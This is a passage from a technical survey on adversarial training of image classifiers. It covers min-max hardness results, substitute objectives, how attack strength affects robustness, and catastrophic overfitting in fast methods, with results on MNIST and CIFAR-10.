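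The inputs form a box of radius 1/2 around the point where every coordinate is 1/2, and rescaling gives any other radius. An attacker who could always tell whether the score can become positive would solve 3-SAT. Approximating the maximum loss is just as hard. With the loss log(1 + e^s), the maximum is 0.97 if a satisfying assignment exists and at most 0.47 otherwise, so an attack that guaranteed a value gap below 0.5 would also solve 3-SAT.

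#### The difficulty carries over to training

Let θ be a single number, and let

g(θ, x) = θs(x) + (θ − 2)²/2.

If s* is the highest score, then φ(θ) = θs* + (θ − 2)²/2 for θ ≥ 0, and φ is steep for all negative θ. Its only stationary point is θ = 2 − s*, which is 1.5 if a satisfying assignment exists and at least 2.5 otherwise. Any method that found a θ where φ has slope smaller than 1/2 in magnitude would therefore solve 3-SAT.

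In this example φ is convex and has one parameter, and g is smooth in θ, so the outer minimization would be easy with exact attacks. The example rules out a polynomial-time guarantee for all losses that are smooth in θ, although people don't use this particular loss to train classifiers.

### Finding a point where neither side moves

Other hardness results concern a pair (θ, δ) rather than θ alone. Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) takes a descent step in θ and an ascent step in δ, then projects each back into its allowed set. A GDA fixed point is a pair that this update leaves unchanged. At such a pair, FOSC is zero and the θ-gradient gives no direction of improvement.

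Such a pair needn't be stationary for φ. Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain*, give the example

g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ³/3, with δ between −2 and 2.

The slope in θ is δ, so a fixed point must have δ = 0. The slope in δ is θ − δ², so θ must also be 0. But at θ = 0 the worst perturbation is δ = −2, with loss 8/3, and φ has slope −2. The minimum of φ is at θ = 1, where δ = −2 and δ = 1 are equally bad. Their slopes in θ are −2 and 1, so no single perturbation makes θ = 1 part of a fixed point.

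This also limits what a method that finds fixed points can achieve for adversarial training. *A Quasi-Newton Subspace Trust Region Algorithm for Nonmonotone Variational Inequalities* (Qiu, Jiang and Chen, 2023) gives such a method for problems where both sets are boxes. The method requires neither concavity nor the PŁ condition. However, the proof that its limit is a fixed point assumes that a matrix of generalized derivatives is invertible at that limit. In the example above, the matrix is invertible at (0, 0), but φ is still steep.

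#### Coupled and separate constraints

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that approximate local min-max points are hard to find. At such a point, neither player can gain more than a tolerance e by moving a distance of at most r while the other stays put. If the loss is smooth with constant ℓ, these points always exist for r up to √(2e/ℓ), but finding one is already hard at r = √(e/ℓ). With ℓ = 1 and e = 0.01, for example, a point exists for every r up to 0.14, but finding one is hard once r reaches 0.1.

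The proof uses coupled constraints, which make the allowed values of δ depend on θ. Adversarial training has separate constraints, known as product constraints in optimization, because the box S is the same for every θ.

Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that approximate GDA fixed points are hard to find even with separate constraints and only one variable per player. Their result uses the complexity class CLS, short for Continuous Local Search. Every problem in CLS is certain to have a solution, for two reasons at once:

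- A search that keeps improving some quantity must eventually stop. Problems with this guarantee form the class PLS.
- A path with a known starting point must have another end. Problems with this guarantee form the class PPAD.

CLS contains exactly the problems that belong to both PLS and PPAD. In a typical one, a small program describes an enormous collection of paths by giving each point's neighbours and a number that increases along the path. Given the start of one path, the task is to find any other end. Following the path works, but it may take exponentially many steps, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known. Kalavasis and colleagues encode these paths in a smooth function on a square, so that every sufficiently accurate GDA fixed point gives such an end.

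"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy. With one variable per player, a grid of order 1/e² points always contains a point that is fixed to within e, so moderate accuracy is easy to reach. Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that any deterministic algorithm that only evaluates the loss and its gradient needs at least on the order of 1/√e evaluations. For e = 10⁻¹⁰, that is on the order of 100,000 evaluations, far more than the number of digits but manageable.

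Results with many variables matter more for neural networks. Kalavasis and colleagues report that other researchers proved PPAD-hardness for separate constraints in 2026, when the number of variables grows with the problem. Since PPAD contains CLS, this is at least as strong as CLS-hardness. Two of their papers prove hardness even for quadratic losses, and another gives an exponential lower bound on the number of evaluations. Separate constraints therefore don't make the joint problem easy.

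#### What this implies for trained networks

A hardness proof shows that no fast algorithm handles every case, under the relevant complexity assumption. The hard cases encode logic problems or long paths, and training on images may never produce anything similar. Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier took only seconds per image on one MNIST network. But no theorem shows that trained networks are easy to attack optimally, and the same verifier ran out of time on some images.

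### How close does a substitute have to be?

The methods below replace φ with a tractable function h. A calculation based on one by Ostrovskii and colleagues shows when a stationary point of h is also useful for φ.

Suppose that h never exceeds φ, that it falls at most τ below φ, and that both become convex once we add (λ/2)‖θ‖². Let p minimize φ(θ′) + λ‖θ′ − θ‖² over θ′, and let q minimize h(θ′) + λ‖θ′ − θ‖². Both of these functions curve upward at least as much as a quadratic of curvature λ, so each exceeds its minimum by at least (λ/2)‖p − q‖² at the other's minimizer. Adding the two inequalities gives

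λ‖p − q‖² ≤ [φ(q) − h(q)] + [h(p) − φ(p)] ≤ τ.

The gradients of the two Moreau envelopes are 2λ(θ − p) and 2λ(θ − q), so they differ by at most 2√(λτ). If training drives the gradient of h's envelope to zero, the norm of the gradient of φ's envelope is at most 2√(λτ) in the limit. With λ = ℓ, this is the same floor as in Jin and colleagues' value-gap theorem.

The inequality uses the gap only at q, which is close to θ when θ is nearly stationary for h. A substitute can therefore approximate φ poorly early in training, as long as it is close to φ where training ends.

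### Training against a fixed attack procedure

Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, replace the worst case with the output of specific attack algorithms. Suppose the attacker has k procedures A₁ to A_k, each of which takes θ and a random seed and returns a perturbation. The attacker runs them all and keeps the one with the highest loss. Training minimizes

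h(θ) = average over seeds of max_i g(θ, A_i(θ)).

Each training step draws new seeds, runs the attacks, selects the best one, and differentiates its loss through every attack step. The gradient therefore includes the term (dδ̂/dθ)ᵀ∇_δ g, which ordinary adversarial training drops. Fiez and colleagues estimate that this gradient takes at most twice as much computation as evaluating the loss after the attack.

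Their theorem requires g to be bounded and its first and second derivatives to be Lipschitz, meaning that they change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. The attack's output and its derivative must also be Lipschitz in θ. Stochastic gradient descent on h then takes on the order of 1/e⁴ steps to find a point where the expected squared gradient norm of h's Moreau envelope is at most e². The theorem doesn't require concavity in δ or a good attack.

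#### Stronger attacks weaken the guarantee

A longer attack can respond more sharply to a change in θ. If g is smooth with constant ℓ, an attack that takes K gradient steps of size a is Lipschitz with constant (1 + aℓ)^K. The bound on its derivative grows like the square of that constant.

For example, if aℓ = 0.1 and all the constants for g are 1, increasing K from 10 to 40 multiplies the theorem's number of training steps by about 43,000. If g is concave in δ, much smaller bounds apply, and the factor is about 78.

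The same constants affect how much we can infer about φ from h. For K = 10, the weak-convexity constant of h in this example is about 40. If the attack's value gap is 0.01, the floor 2√(λτ) is 1.3, compared with 0.2 when λ = 1. A longer attack may reduce τ, but it can also increase λ.

These exponential bounds may be pessimistic. On an MNIST network, Fiez and colleagues measured the length of the full gradient for attacks of 20 to 100 steps, at four stages of training, and found that it didn't grow exponentially with the number of steps. They did not measure how fast the gradient changes with θ, which the theorem also depends on.

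#### Why PGD doesn't qualify

The theorem excludes the usual PGD attack because clipping puts kinks in the attack's output. Fiez and colleagues show this with g(θ, δ) = θδ, where θ lies between 0 and 10 and δ between 0 and 1. One projected step of size a from δ = 0 gives δ̂ = min(1, aθ), so the loss after the attack is θ · min(1, aθ). The slope of this loss in θ drops from 2 to 1 at θ = 1/a. Weak convexity rules out such downward jumps, so the proof fails. Sign steps are also a problem because the perturbation jumps when a gradient sign flips.

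In their MNIST experiment, Fiez and colleagues therefore used ten steps of plain gradient ascent, without signs or projection. Training with the full gradient gave higher accuracy under attack than with the frozen gradient, and both did better than ordinary training. But without projection, the perturbations had no preset size limit, so the results don't show robustness within a given radius. The network also contained ReLUs, which the theorem excludes.

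#### The limit depends on the attack

Minimizing h can fail to minimize φ, as the two-peaked loss from the previous section shows. If the attack always climbs to the left peak, then h(θ) = (θ − 1)², which has its minimum at θ = 1, where φ has slope 4. Differentiating through the attack doesn't change this, because ∇_δ g is zero at the peak. Adding a second attack that climbs to the right peak solves the problem, because the larger of the two losses is then exactly φ.

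Fiez and colleagues found a similar dependence in a small test with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce realistic data and a discriminator learns to detect its output. The generator had one parameter, whose correct value was 0. When the discriminator started between −0.5 and 1 and took 100 ascent steps, training did not reach 0 with either the full or the frozen gradient, though it came closer with the full gradient. With 1,000 steps, training reached 0 with both.

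### Adding an implicit gradient to one attack step

Zhang and colleagues treat adversarial training as a bilevel problem, in which the solution of one optimization problem enters the objective of another. In their method, Fast-BAT, the attacker maximizes a linear approximation of the loss, minus a penalty on the squared distance from a starting perturbation z. This inner problem is strongly concave for any network, and its solution is one projected gradient step without a sign:

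δ̂(θ) = clip(z + a∇_δ g(θ, z)),

where a smaller penalty gives a larger step size a.

Because this formula is explicit, we can calculate how δ̂ changes with θ. A clipped coordinate stays fixed when θ changes slightly. Any other coordinate i changes *a* times as fast as the slope ∂g/∂δ_i does. The implicit-gradient term is the sum of these rates of change, each multiplied by the loss's slope in that coordinate. If the attack clips every coordinate, the term is zero and training uses the frozen gradient.

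With the full derivative, this is gradient descent on the loss after a single attack step, so it resembles Fiez and colleagues' method with K = 1. As in the θδ example, the clipping creates downward jumps in the slope. In Zhang and colleagues' image experiments, models trained with Fast-BAT resisted sign-based PGD better than models trained with several other fast methods. Fast-BAT's inner problem is concave only because the method replaces the true loss with a linear approximation, so solving that problem exactly does not make the value gap for the true loss small. On the two-peaked loss, a small step from z = −0.8 stays on the left side, and the loss after the attack is again zero at θ = 1.

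### One attack for each class

*Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) replaces the box with a short list of perturbations. On MNIST, the method attacks each image ten times, once for each class. Attack j takes projected gradient steps that increase the score of class j minus the score of the correct class. When j is the correct class, this difference is always zero, so the list includes the original image.

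The robust loss on one example becomes the largest of ten numbers, ℓ₀ to ℓ₉. To put this in a form that the theory covers, they write it as

max of t₀ℓ₀ + … + t₉ℓ₉ over weights t_j ≥ 0 that sum to 1.

The weighted sum of the losses is largest when all the weight is on the largest loss. This sum is linear in the weights and therefore concave, even though the loss isn't concave in the perturbation. The algorithm subtracts a small multiple of the squared distance between the weights and a fixed set of weights, which makes the inner problem strongly concave. It takes several accelerated ascent steps on the weights and then one descent step on θ.

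For smooth losses, the theorem guarantees a point that is first-order stationary in both θ and the weights to within e. Reaching it takes on the order of 1/e^3.5 gradient computations, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a tolerance ten times smaller requires about 3,200 times as many. Because the perturbations depend on θ, the theorem applies to the true list only if the gradient accounts for how they change with θ.

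#### How much can the list miss?

Even perfect targeted attacks can miss the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy, because that loss depends on all the class scores together. Suppose each attack finds the true maximum of its score difference, and let M be the largest of these maxima over the nine wrong classes. The best perturbation in the list then has a loss of at least log(1 + e^M), while the true maximum is at most log(1 + 9e^M). The value gap is therefore less than log 9, or about 2.2. If the correct class's score exceeds every other score by at least 3 throughout the box, then M is at most −3 and the gap is at most about 0.32. Real targeted attacks can also stop at local maxima, which can make the gap larger.

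#### Results on MNIST

The table gives accuracies from Nouiehed and colleagues under 40-step PGD. The comparison methods are standard PGD training and a method that won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge.

| Training method | Training ε | No attack (%) | PGD, ε = 0.2 (%) | PGD, ε = 0.3 (%) | PGD, ε = 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 0.35 | 98.58 | 94.64 | 91.41 | 78.67 |
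| Challenge winner | 0.40 | 97.21 | 95.01 | 94.36 | 94.11 |
| One attack per class | 0.40 | 98.20 | 96.00 | 95.17 | 94.22 |

In the fairest comparison, with both methods trained at ε = 0.40, using one attack per class improved accuracy under PGD by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. Such small differences may not reflect true robustness, because PGD missed many vulnerable images at large radii in Tjeng and colleagues' tests on other MNIST networks. Nouiehed and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover the experiment, because they left out the quadratic penalty and because ReLUs and projection make the loss nonsmooth.

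#### The same form with orthogonal weights

In *A Retraction-Free Method for Nonsmooth Minimax Optimization over a Compact Manifold*, Avbat, Hu and Deng (2025) use targeted attacks in a similar way but constrain the network's weight matrices to have orthonormal columns. Such matrices form a curved surface, or manifold. Many algorithms return to the manifold after each step, which requires computationally intensive matrix operations. Their method instead adds a penalty for leaving the manifold, and they prove that it converges to a stationary point of the constrained problem. When the inner problem is concave, the method needs on the order of 1/e⁴ gradient computations, or 1/e³ with an added quadratic penalty.

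Their training objective uses the same class weights for every image, which makes it weaker than taking a separate maximum for each image. Suppose two attacks give losses of 3 and 0 on one image, and 0 and 3 on another. The average of the separate maxima is 3, but shared weights give an average of at most 1.5. The worst targeted attack on each image can therefore have little influence on training.

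Trained with five-step attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reached 80.22% accuracy without an attack and 69.11% under 40-step PGD with ε = 0.02, or about 5/255. A simpler version reached 75.06% and 66.01%, and an earlier manifold method reached 66.22% and 56.19%. The new method also had the highest accuracy under PGD on the other four datasets. All three methods optimize the same kind of objective, so these results support the new optimizer but don't show how it compares with ordinary PGD training.

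### Replacing the loss with a Taylor polynomial

Ostrovskii and colleagues make the inner problem easier by approximating the loss in δ. Their method expands g(θ, δ) around a fixed perturbation, such as δ = 0, and keeps terms up to order k:

- With k = 0, the approximation is g(θ, 0), and the method becomes ordinary training.
- With k = 1, it is linear in δ. Its maximum over the box is g(θ, 0) + ε‖∇_δ g(θ, 0)‖₁, at the corner that FGSM chooses.
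- With k = 2, it is quadratic. An algorithm can find its global maximum efficiently when S is a Euclidean ball, even if the quadratic isn't concave.

For k ≥ 3, maximizing the polynomial is intractable in general.

Unusually, the method's theorem can be used to derive a guarantee for φ. Let D be the largest Euclidean distance between two points of S, and suppose the k-th derivative of g in δ is Lipschitz with constant ρ. The polynomial then differs from g by at most ρD^(k+1)/(k+1)!. By the comparison of envelopes above, a nearly stationary point of the substitute is also nearly stationary for φ if S is small enough. The result requires g to be smooth in θ and in δ, but not concave in δ.

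For a tolerance e, D can be as large as order e when k = 1 and order e^(2/3) when k = 2. Ostrovskii and colleagues construct losses for which the substitution fails on larger sets, so these limits are nearly the best possible.

#### What happens as the set shrinks

The loss θδ − δ³/3 shows the effect. Its Taylor expansion around δ = 0 is θδ for both k = 1 and k = 2. If δ lies between −r and r, the substitute is h(θ) = r|θ|, which is minimized at θ = 0, while φ is minimized at θ = r²/4. With r = 2, the two minimizers are 1 apart, and φ has slope −2 at θ = 0. With r = 0.2, they are only 0.01 apart, and the slope at θ = 0 is −0.2.

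#### Are image perturbations small enough?

A perturbation too small for a person to notice can still have a large Euclidean norm, because it changes thousands of pixels. For the CIFAR-10 box with ε = 8/255, D is about 3.5. With k = 1, the envelope gradients of h and φ differ by at most about 2D√(ℓρ), which is about 7 if ℓ and ρ are both 1. Lowering this bound to 0.1 would require an ε of about 0.1/255. Expanding around the centre of the box only halves the bound.

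A second-order expansion allows a larger set when the tolerance is small, but it requires many more gradient computations. Their number is of order 1/e² for the linear expansion (k = 1) and 1/e^(13/3) for the quadratic one (k = 2), so reducing e from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by 100 and by about 21,500, respectively. The quadratic method also needs second derivatives, and its convergence theorem requires S to be a ball. For ReLU networks, even the assumptions for k = 1 fail, because the slope in δ jumps.

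### An attacker who only climbs

Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2020), in *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium*, restrict the attacker to continuous paths that start at the current perturbation. The loss must keep rising along the path at a rate above e, except that the path may cross nearly flat regions if the loss curves upward strongly enough along it. This exception lets the attacker escape from a saddle point. The attacker may not pass through lower loss to reach a higher maximum.

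The greedy maximum is the highest loss that such a path can reach. A pair (θ*, δ*) is a greedy adversarial equilibrium if δ* is approximately a local maximum of the loss at θ*, and θ* is approximately a local minimum of the greedy maximum for an attacker who starts at δ*. Unlike an ordinary GDA fixed point, this equilibrium accounts for how the attacker would respond to a change in θ.

The greedy maximum can be discontinuous in θ, because a small change in θ may create a dip that blocks the attacker's path to a high peak. Mangoubi and Vishnoi therefore truncate the greedy maximum and average it over random changes to θ before looking for a local minimum.

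Their algorithm reaches an approximate equilibrium from any starting point. The number of evaluations is polynomial in the number of variables, the inverse tolerances, the size of the loss and the Lipschitz constant of its second derivatives. The algorithm doesn't require concavity, but the loss must be bounded, and cross-entropy is not. It uses second derivatives in δ but no gradients in θ, and working without those gradients would take a lot of computation for a network with millions of parameters.

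The theorem covers perturbations of any size, whereas adversarial training restricts them to S. Mangoubi and Vishnoi point out that the PPAD-hardness results for constrained problems therefore don't conflict with their theorem.

An equilibrium can still be far from stationary for φ. In the two-peaked example, an attacker at the left peak cannot reach the right one by only climbing, so near θ = 1 the greedy maximum from δ = −0.5 is (θ − 1)². Averaging over small random changes to θ only adds a constant, so θ = 1 remains a minimum.

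### Which limits are stationary for the original loss?

In the table, e is the tolerance of each guarantee, and τ is how far the substitute falls below φ near the end of training.

| Method | What training minimizes | Guarantee | What it gives up | Is the limit stationary for φ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiez and colleagues | Highest loss reached by a fixed set of attacks | Nearly stationary for this loss after order 1/e⁴ steps | The full maximum, and attacks that clip or use signs | Only up to an error of 2√(λτ) |
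| Nouiehed and colleagues | Highest loss among one attack per class | Nearly stationary for this loss after order 1/e^3.5 gradient computations | All perturbations outside the list | Only up to an error of 2√(λτ) |
| Ostrovskii and colleagues | Maximum of a Taylor polynomial | Nearly stationary after order 1/e² gradient computations for k = 1, or 1/e^(13/3) for k = 2 | Large perturbation sets and ReLUs | Yes, approximately, if S is small enough |
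| Mangoubi and Vishnoi | Highest loss that a climbing attacker can reach | Approximate equilibrium after polynomially many evaluations | The limit on δ, and peaks across a valley | Not in general |
| Zhang and colleagues | Loss after one projected gradient step | Follows the gradient of this loss, except where clipping starts or stops | The full maximum | Not in general |

The error 2√(λτ) applies only where h is weakly convex, so clipping can invalidate it for attacks constrained to a box. Calculating it also requires an upper bound on φ, which attacks can't provide.

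Sinha and colleagues' distance penalty also changes the target, and a large enough penalty provides such an upper bound. DDi keeps φ as the target, but its descent guarantee needs exact worst-case perturbations that represent all the conflicting gradients, so DDi does not avoid any of the hardness of the inner problem.

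## What happens to trained models when the training attack is made weaker or stronger?

Improving a very weak training attack makes a model much more robust, but improving a decent one adds little. This partly agrees with the convergence theorems, which predict that a better attack lowers the error floor. The experiments test the theorems only indirectly, because most report accuracy on attacked test images, while the theorems bound the gradient of the robust loss on the training examples.

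Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, varied the number of attack steps. They took networks already trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, trained them for 30 more epochs against PGD, and tested them with AutoAttack.

| PGD steps in training | Accuracy under AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 (%) | Training time (minutes) |
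|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.12 | 16.49 | 15 |
| 5 | 45.46 | 22.27 | 28 |
| 10 | 45.38 | 22.62 | 50 |

Going from two steps to five raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points at the smaller radius and 5.8 at the larger one, where the loss can curve more. Going from five to ten changed accuracy by less than 0.4 points. We would expect so small a change if five steps already came close to the maximum, but also if both attacks missed the same higher maxima.

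The size of the steps matters too. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts gave each attack a total reach of 2.5ε, so even two steps could cross the whole box. In the CIFAR-10 tests in *Amata*, two-step training gave 31.70% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.31% for ten-step training. The two-step model was also more accurate on unattacked images, which suggests that its training attack often stopped well short of the edge. Wang and colleagues fixed the step size at ε/6, so twelve steps could cross the box, and found almost no change in final robustness when they varied the number of steps from 10 to 40.

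### Does the attack have to be accurate from the start?

Wang and colleagues trained a model for 120 epochs, using FGSM instead of PGD for the first 20. The final model was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. Late in training, its PGD attacks also ended closer to first-order stationarity, as measured by FOSC. More than 35% of its FOSC values were below 0.1, compared with less than 30% for the model trained only with PGD.

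Theory can explain why a poor early attack does no lasting harm, since the comparison of Moreau envelopes showed that a substitute for φ needs to be accurate only near the point where training ends. This result doesn't explain why starting with a weak attack would help. Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard examples may interfere with learning useful features early on, which is consistent with the gains Liu and colleagues obtained by gradually increasing ε.

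Wang and colleagues then built a training schedule on this idea, with a FOSC tolerance that began at 0.5 and fell steadily to zero by epoch 100. PGD stopped on an image once its FOSC was below the current tolerance, or after ten steps. The table compares this schedule with standard PGD training on CIFAR-10, for an eight-layer network and a WideResNet, a much wider ResNet. The Carlini–Wagner attack raises the score of a wrong class relative to the correct one instead of maximizing cross-entropy.

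| Test attack | Eight-layer, standard (%) | Eight-layer, FOSC schedule (%) | WideResNet, standard (%) | WideResNet, FOSC schedule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.31 | 72.17 | 87.3 | 85.03 |
| FGSM | 48.65 | 52.81 | 56.1 | 63.53 |
| 20-step PGD | 40.02 | 42.40 | 45.8 | 48.70 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 36.33 | 37.26 | 46.8 | 47.27 |

The schedule improved accuracy under every attack, but the gain was smaller under stronger attacks. On the WideResNet, the gain was 7.4 points under FGSM, 2.9 under 20-step PGD and 0.5 under Carlini–Wagner. These tests date from 2019, before AutoAttack, and the gain might have been even smaller under that attack.

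*Amata* reran the FOSC schedule on a ResNet-18 and got less favourable results. The schedule beat ten-step PGD training by only 0.4 points under 20-step PGD, lost to it by 4 points under Carlini–Wagner, and took 13% longer. *Amata*'s own schedule does not use FOSC and instead raises the number of steps from 2 to 10 during training. It reached 47.62% under 20-step PGD, about the same as ten-step training, in 62% of the training time. There is therefore better evidence that weak early attacks save computation than that they make the final model more robust.

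### Can one attack step per update be enough?

Attacks that need much less computation can also work. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) compute the gradients for both the parameters and the input in one backward pass. They use these gradients to take a descent step in θ and a signed step of size ε in δ at the same time. They repeat this m times on each batch, and make m times fewer passes through the data to compensate. Each new batch starts from the previous batch's perturbations, even though those were computed for different images.

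The attack in this "free" training is always slightly out of date because each step in δ uses the gradient at the old θ. But with m = 8, free training gave 46.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.84% for seven-step PGD training. It took 785 minutes, about the same as ordinary training, while PGD training took 5,418. With m = 2, accuracy was only 33.92%, so several repeats were necessary. The method is still used, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

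In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) suspected that free training works mainly because its attacks don't start at the original image. They tried a single FGSM step from a random point in the box, followed by clipping. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 against 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The two middle columns are calculations that assume a loss linear in δ and ignore the limits on pixel values.

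| Starting point | Step size | Coordinates that end at their limit (%) | Share of the largest possible loss increase (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 100 | 100 | 0.00 |
| Random | 8/255 | 50 | 75 | 44.01 |
| Random | 10/255 | 62.5 | 86 | 46.06 |
| Random | 16/255 | 100 | 100 | 0.00 |

The two attacks that always end at a corner of the box find the exact maximum of a linear loss, but training with either one produced models with no robustness. Training with attacks that fell 14% or 25% short of the maximum possible increase worked well. An attack's accuracy on a simple loss therefore doesn't predict the result of training with it.

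Wong and colleagues' one-step training with random starts matched the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training, and they conclude that it is as effective. But Wong and colleagues also trained a seven-step PGD model with the same speed-ups, and it reached 50.69%, 4.6 points higher than their one-step model. It took 69 minutes to train instead of 12. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found a larger difference under AutoAttack, with 35.97% for training with one random-start step of size ε and 45.38% for ten-step PGD.

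On MNIST, one-step training produced networks nearly as robust as PGD training did. Wong and colleagues trained small networks both ways with ε = 0.3. Accuracy under PGD at that radius was 88.77% after one-step training and 89.90% after PGD training. At ε = 0.1, exact verification gave accuracies of 96.8% and 96.7%, respectively.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses its resistance to PGD but still resists the one-step attack used in training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, with no sign of the failure in the training loss.

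A simple example shows how this can happen. Let s measure the distance along the line from the original image (s = 0) to the corner that FGSM chooses (s = 1).

1. Early in training, the loss along this line is 0.5 + s. FGSM jumps to s = 1 and finds the maximum, 1.5.
2. The next updates lower the loss at s = 1. They can do this by lowering the whole line or by bending only its far end downward. Both changes reduce the training loss.
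3. Suppose the line bends until the loss is 0.5 + 5.6s − 6s². The slope at s = 0 is still positive, so FGSM still jumps to s = 1, where the loss is now only 0.1.
4. The maximum is now 1.81, at about s = 0.47. PGD with steps of 0.1 climbs to between 0.4 and 0.5 and comes within 0.03 of it, but FGSM has a value gap of 1.71.
5. Training continues at s = 1, where the loss is already low, so nothing pushes the hump down.

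Real networks show signs of such a hump. When Wong and colleagues attacked a robust model with PGD, most of the perturbation's coordinates ended near their limits. With a collapsed model, more of them ended between zero and the limits.

#### Is the inner maximization to blame?

The inner maximization fails, since the value gap becomes large. The floor in Jin and colleagues' theorem grows in proportion to this gap, so the collapse doesn't contradict the theory. FGSM is the same algorithm before and after the collapse, but θ moves to a region where FGSM works badly.

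The convergence theorems assume a bound on the attack's error that holds throughout training. But training lowers the loss that the attack reaches, and it can do so by making the attack less able to find the worst case. The attack's accuracy at the start of training is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy later.

FOSC would detect the problem in this example. The slope at s = 1 is −6.4, so moving back to s = 0 has a predicted gain of 6.4, and FOSC is at least that large. With the two-peaked loss in an earlier section, by contrast, FOSC stayed at zero while training went wrong.

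Recent papers offer other explanations for why θ moves this way. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular response from a model. On this view, the network learns to recognize traces of the attack instead of useful features of the image. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* attributes the collapse to weight drift that isn't reflected in the training loss. Both explanations are compatible with a bent loss, because a network that recognizes full-strength FGSM perturbations could have a low loss at the corner and a high loss halfway there.

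*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the problem affects free training and training with random starts as well as plain FGSM. Zhong and colleagues found that even 20-step training can collapse when the attacks are sparse.

#### Which remedies restore the attack's accuracy?

The simplest remedy is to detect the collapse and stop training, which Wong and colleagues did by running five-step PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopping if accuracy against it suddenly dropped. With this check, the two methods that had failed in their table reached 38.86% (FGSM from the original image) and 40.38% (random starts with a step of 16/255), both below the best one-step result.

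Random starts only make a collapse less likely. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that the recommended step of 10/255 led to catastrophic overfitting when training ran for longer with a different learning-rate schedule, and the step had to be reduced to 7/255. *SORA* (2026) describes many later variants, including some that add larger random noise and others that choose a step size for each image.

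Another approach changes the model so that one attack step is enough. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* proposes GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the direction of the input gradient similar when random noise is added to the input. This makes the loss closer to linear across the box, so FGSM gets closer to the maximum. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) achieves a similar effect by adding noise to the image, and attributes the benefit to a more linear loss rather than to more varied training data.

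GradAlign requires a lot of extra computation because it differentiates through a gradient. In Tsiligkaridis and Roberts' CIFAR-10 test, training with GradAlign took 31.8 minutes and reached 36.42% accuracy under AutoAttack. Training with five-step PGD took 28.3 minutes and reached 45.46%, so the time was better spent on a stronger attack. However, they had to use a lower learning rate for GradAlign, which may have reduced its accuracy.

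### Adjusting the number of steps during training

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts use a different attack to decide how many steps a model needs. Their Frank–Wolfe attack repeatedly moves part of the way toward the corner that FGSM would choose from the current perturbation:

δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γε · sign(∇_δ g(θ, δ)),

where γ lies between 0 and 1. It needs no clipping, because an average of two points in the box is also in the box.

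If no gradient sign changes during the attack, the perturbation ends at a corner, where it has its greatest possible Euclidean length, ε√d for d coordinates. Sign changes make it shorter. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts call the perturbation's length divided by ε√d its distortion, which therefore measures how consistent the gradient signs were. If two steps have equal weight and a fraction p of the signs change between them, the distortion is √(1 − p). This is 0.95 when 10% of the signs change and 0.84 when 30% do. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts observed as few as 10% of the signs changing in robust models, and more than 30% in models that had collapsed.

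During FGSM training, distortion dropped at the same time as accuracy under PGD. A two-step Frank–Wolfe attack was enough to detect the drop in distortion, although it fooled the collapsed model on only 16% of the images. Measuring distortion can therefore reveal a collapse even when the attack used to measure it fails on most images.

Their adaptive method measures distortion on the first few batches of every epoch. If the average is above a threshold, the method halves the number of attack steps for the rest of the epoch; otherwise it adds two. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, this gave 45.09% accuracy under AutoAttack in 16.9 minutes, close to the result of ten-step PGD training in a third of the time. Most of the saving came from using short attacks rather than from adapting their length, since training with a fixed two-step PGD attack gave 44.12% in 15.3 minutes.

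### Noise in the outer minimization

Even with a perfect attack, convergence would still depend on the other half of the training loop, the step in θ. In Wang and colleagues' convergence theorem, the term that shrinks during training is proportional to σ, which measures how much gradients vary between random batches. Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues found that this kind of variation increases with the attack radius (*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, 2022). Between ε = 0 and ε = 10/255, the average length of the gradient on a single example rose from 4.25 to 14.21, and the variance rose from 118 to 254. When they reduced the learning rate, both quantities fell in ordinary training but rose in adversarial training.

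Their remedy, ENGM, shortens each example's gradient if it exceeds a fixed length, then averages the gradients over the batch. With the same ten-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.77% to 49.24%. The gain is about twice what Tsiligkaridis and Roberts obtained at this radius by going from two attack steps to ten, although the two experiments used different training schedules. ENGM needs a separate backward pass for each example, so an update takes 5.06 seconds instead of 0.60. A version that estimates each gradient's length from the input gradient takes 0.75 seconds per update and reached 48.06%.

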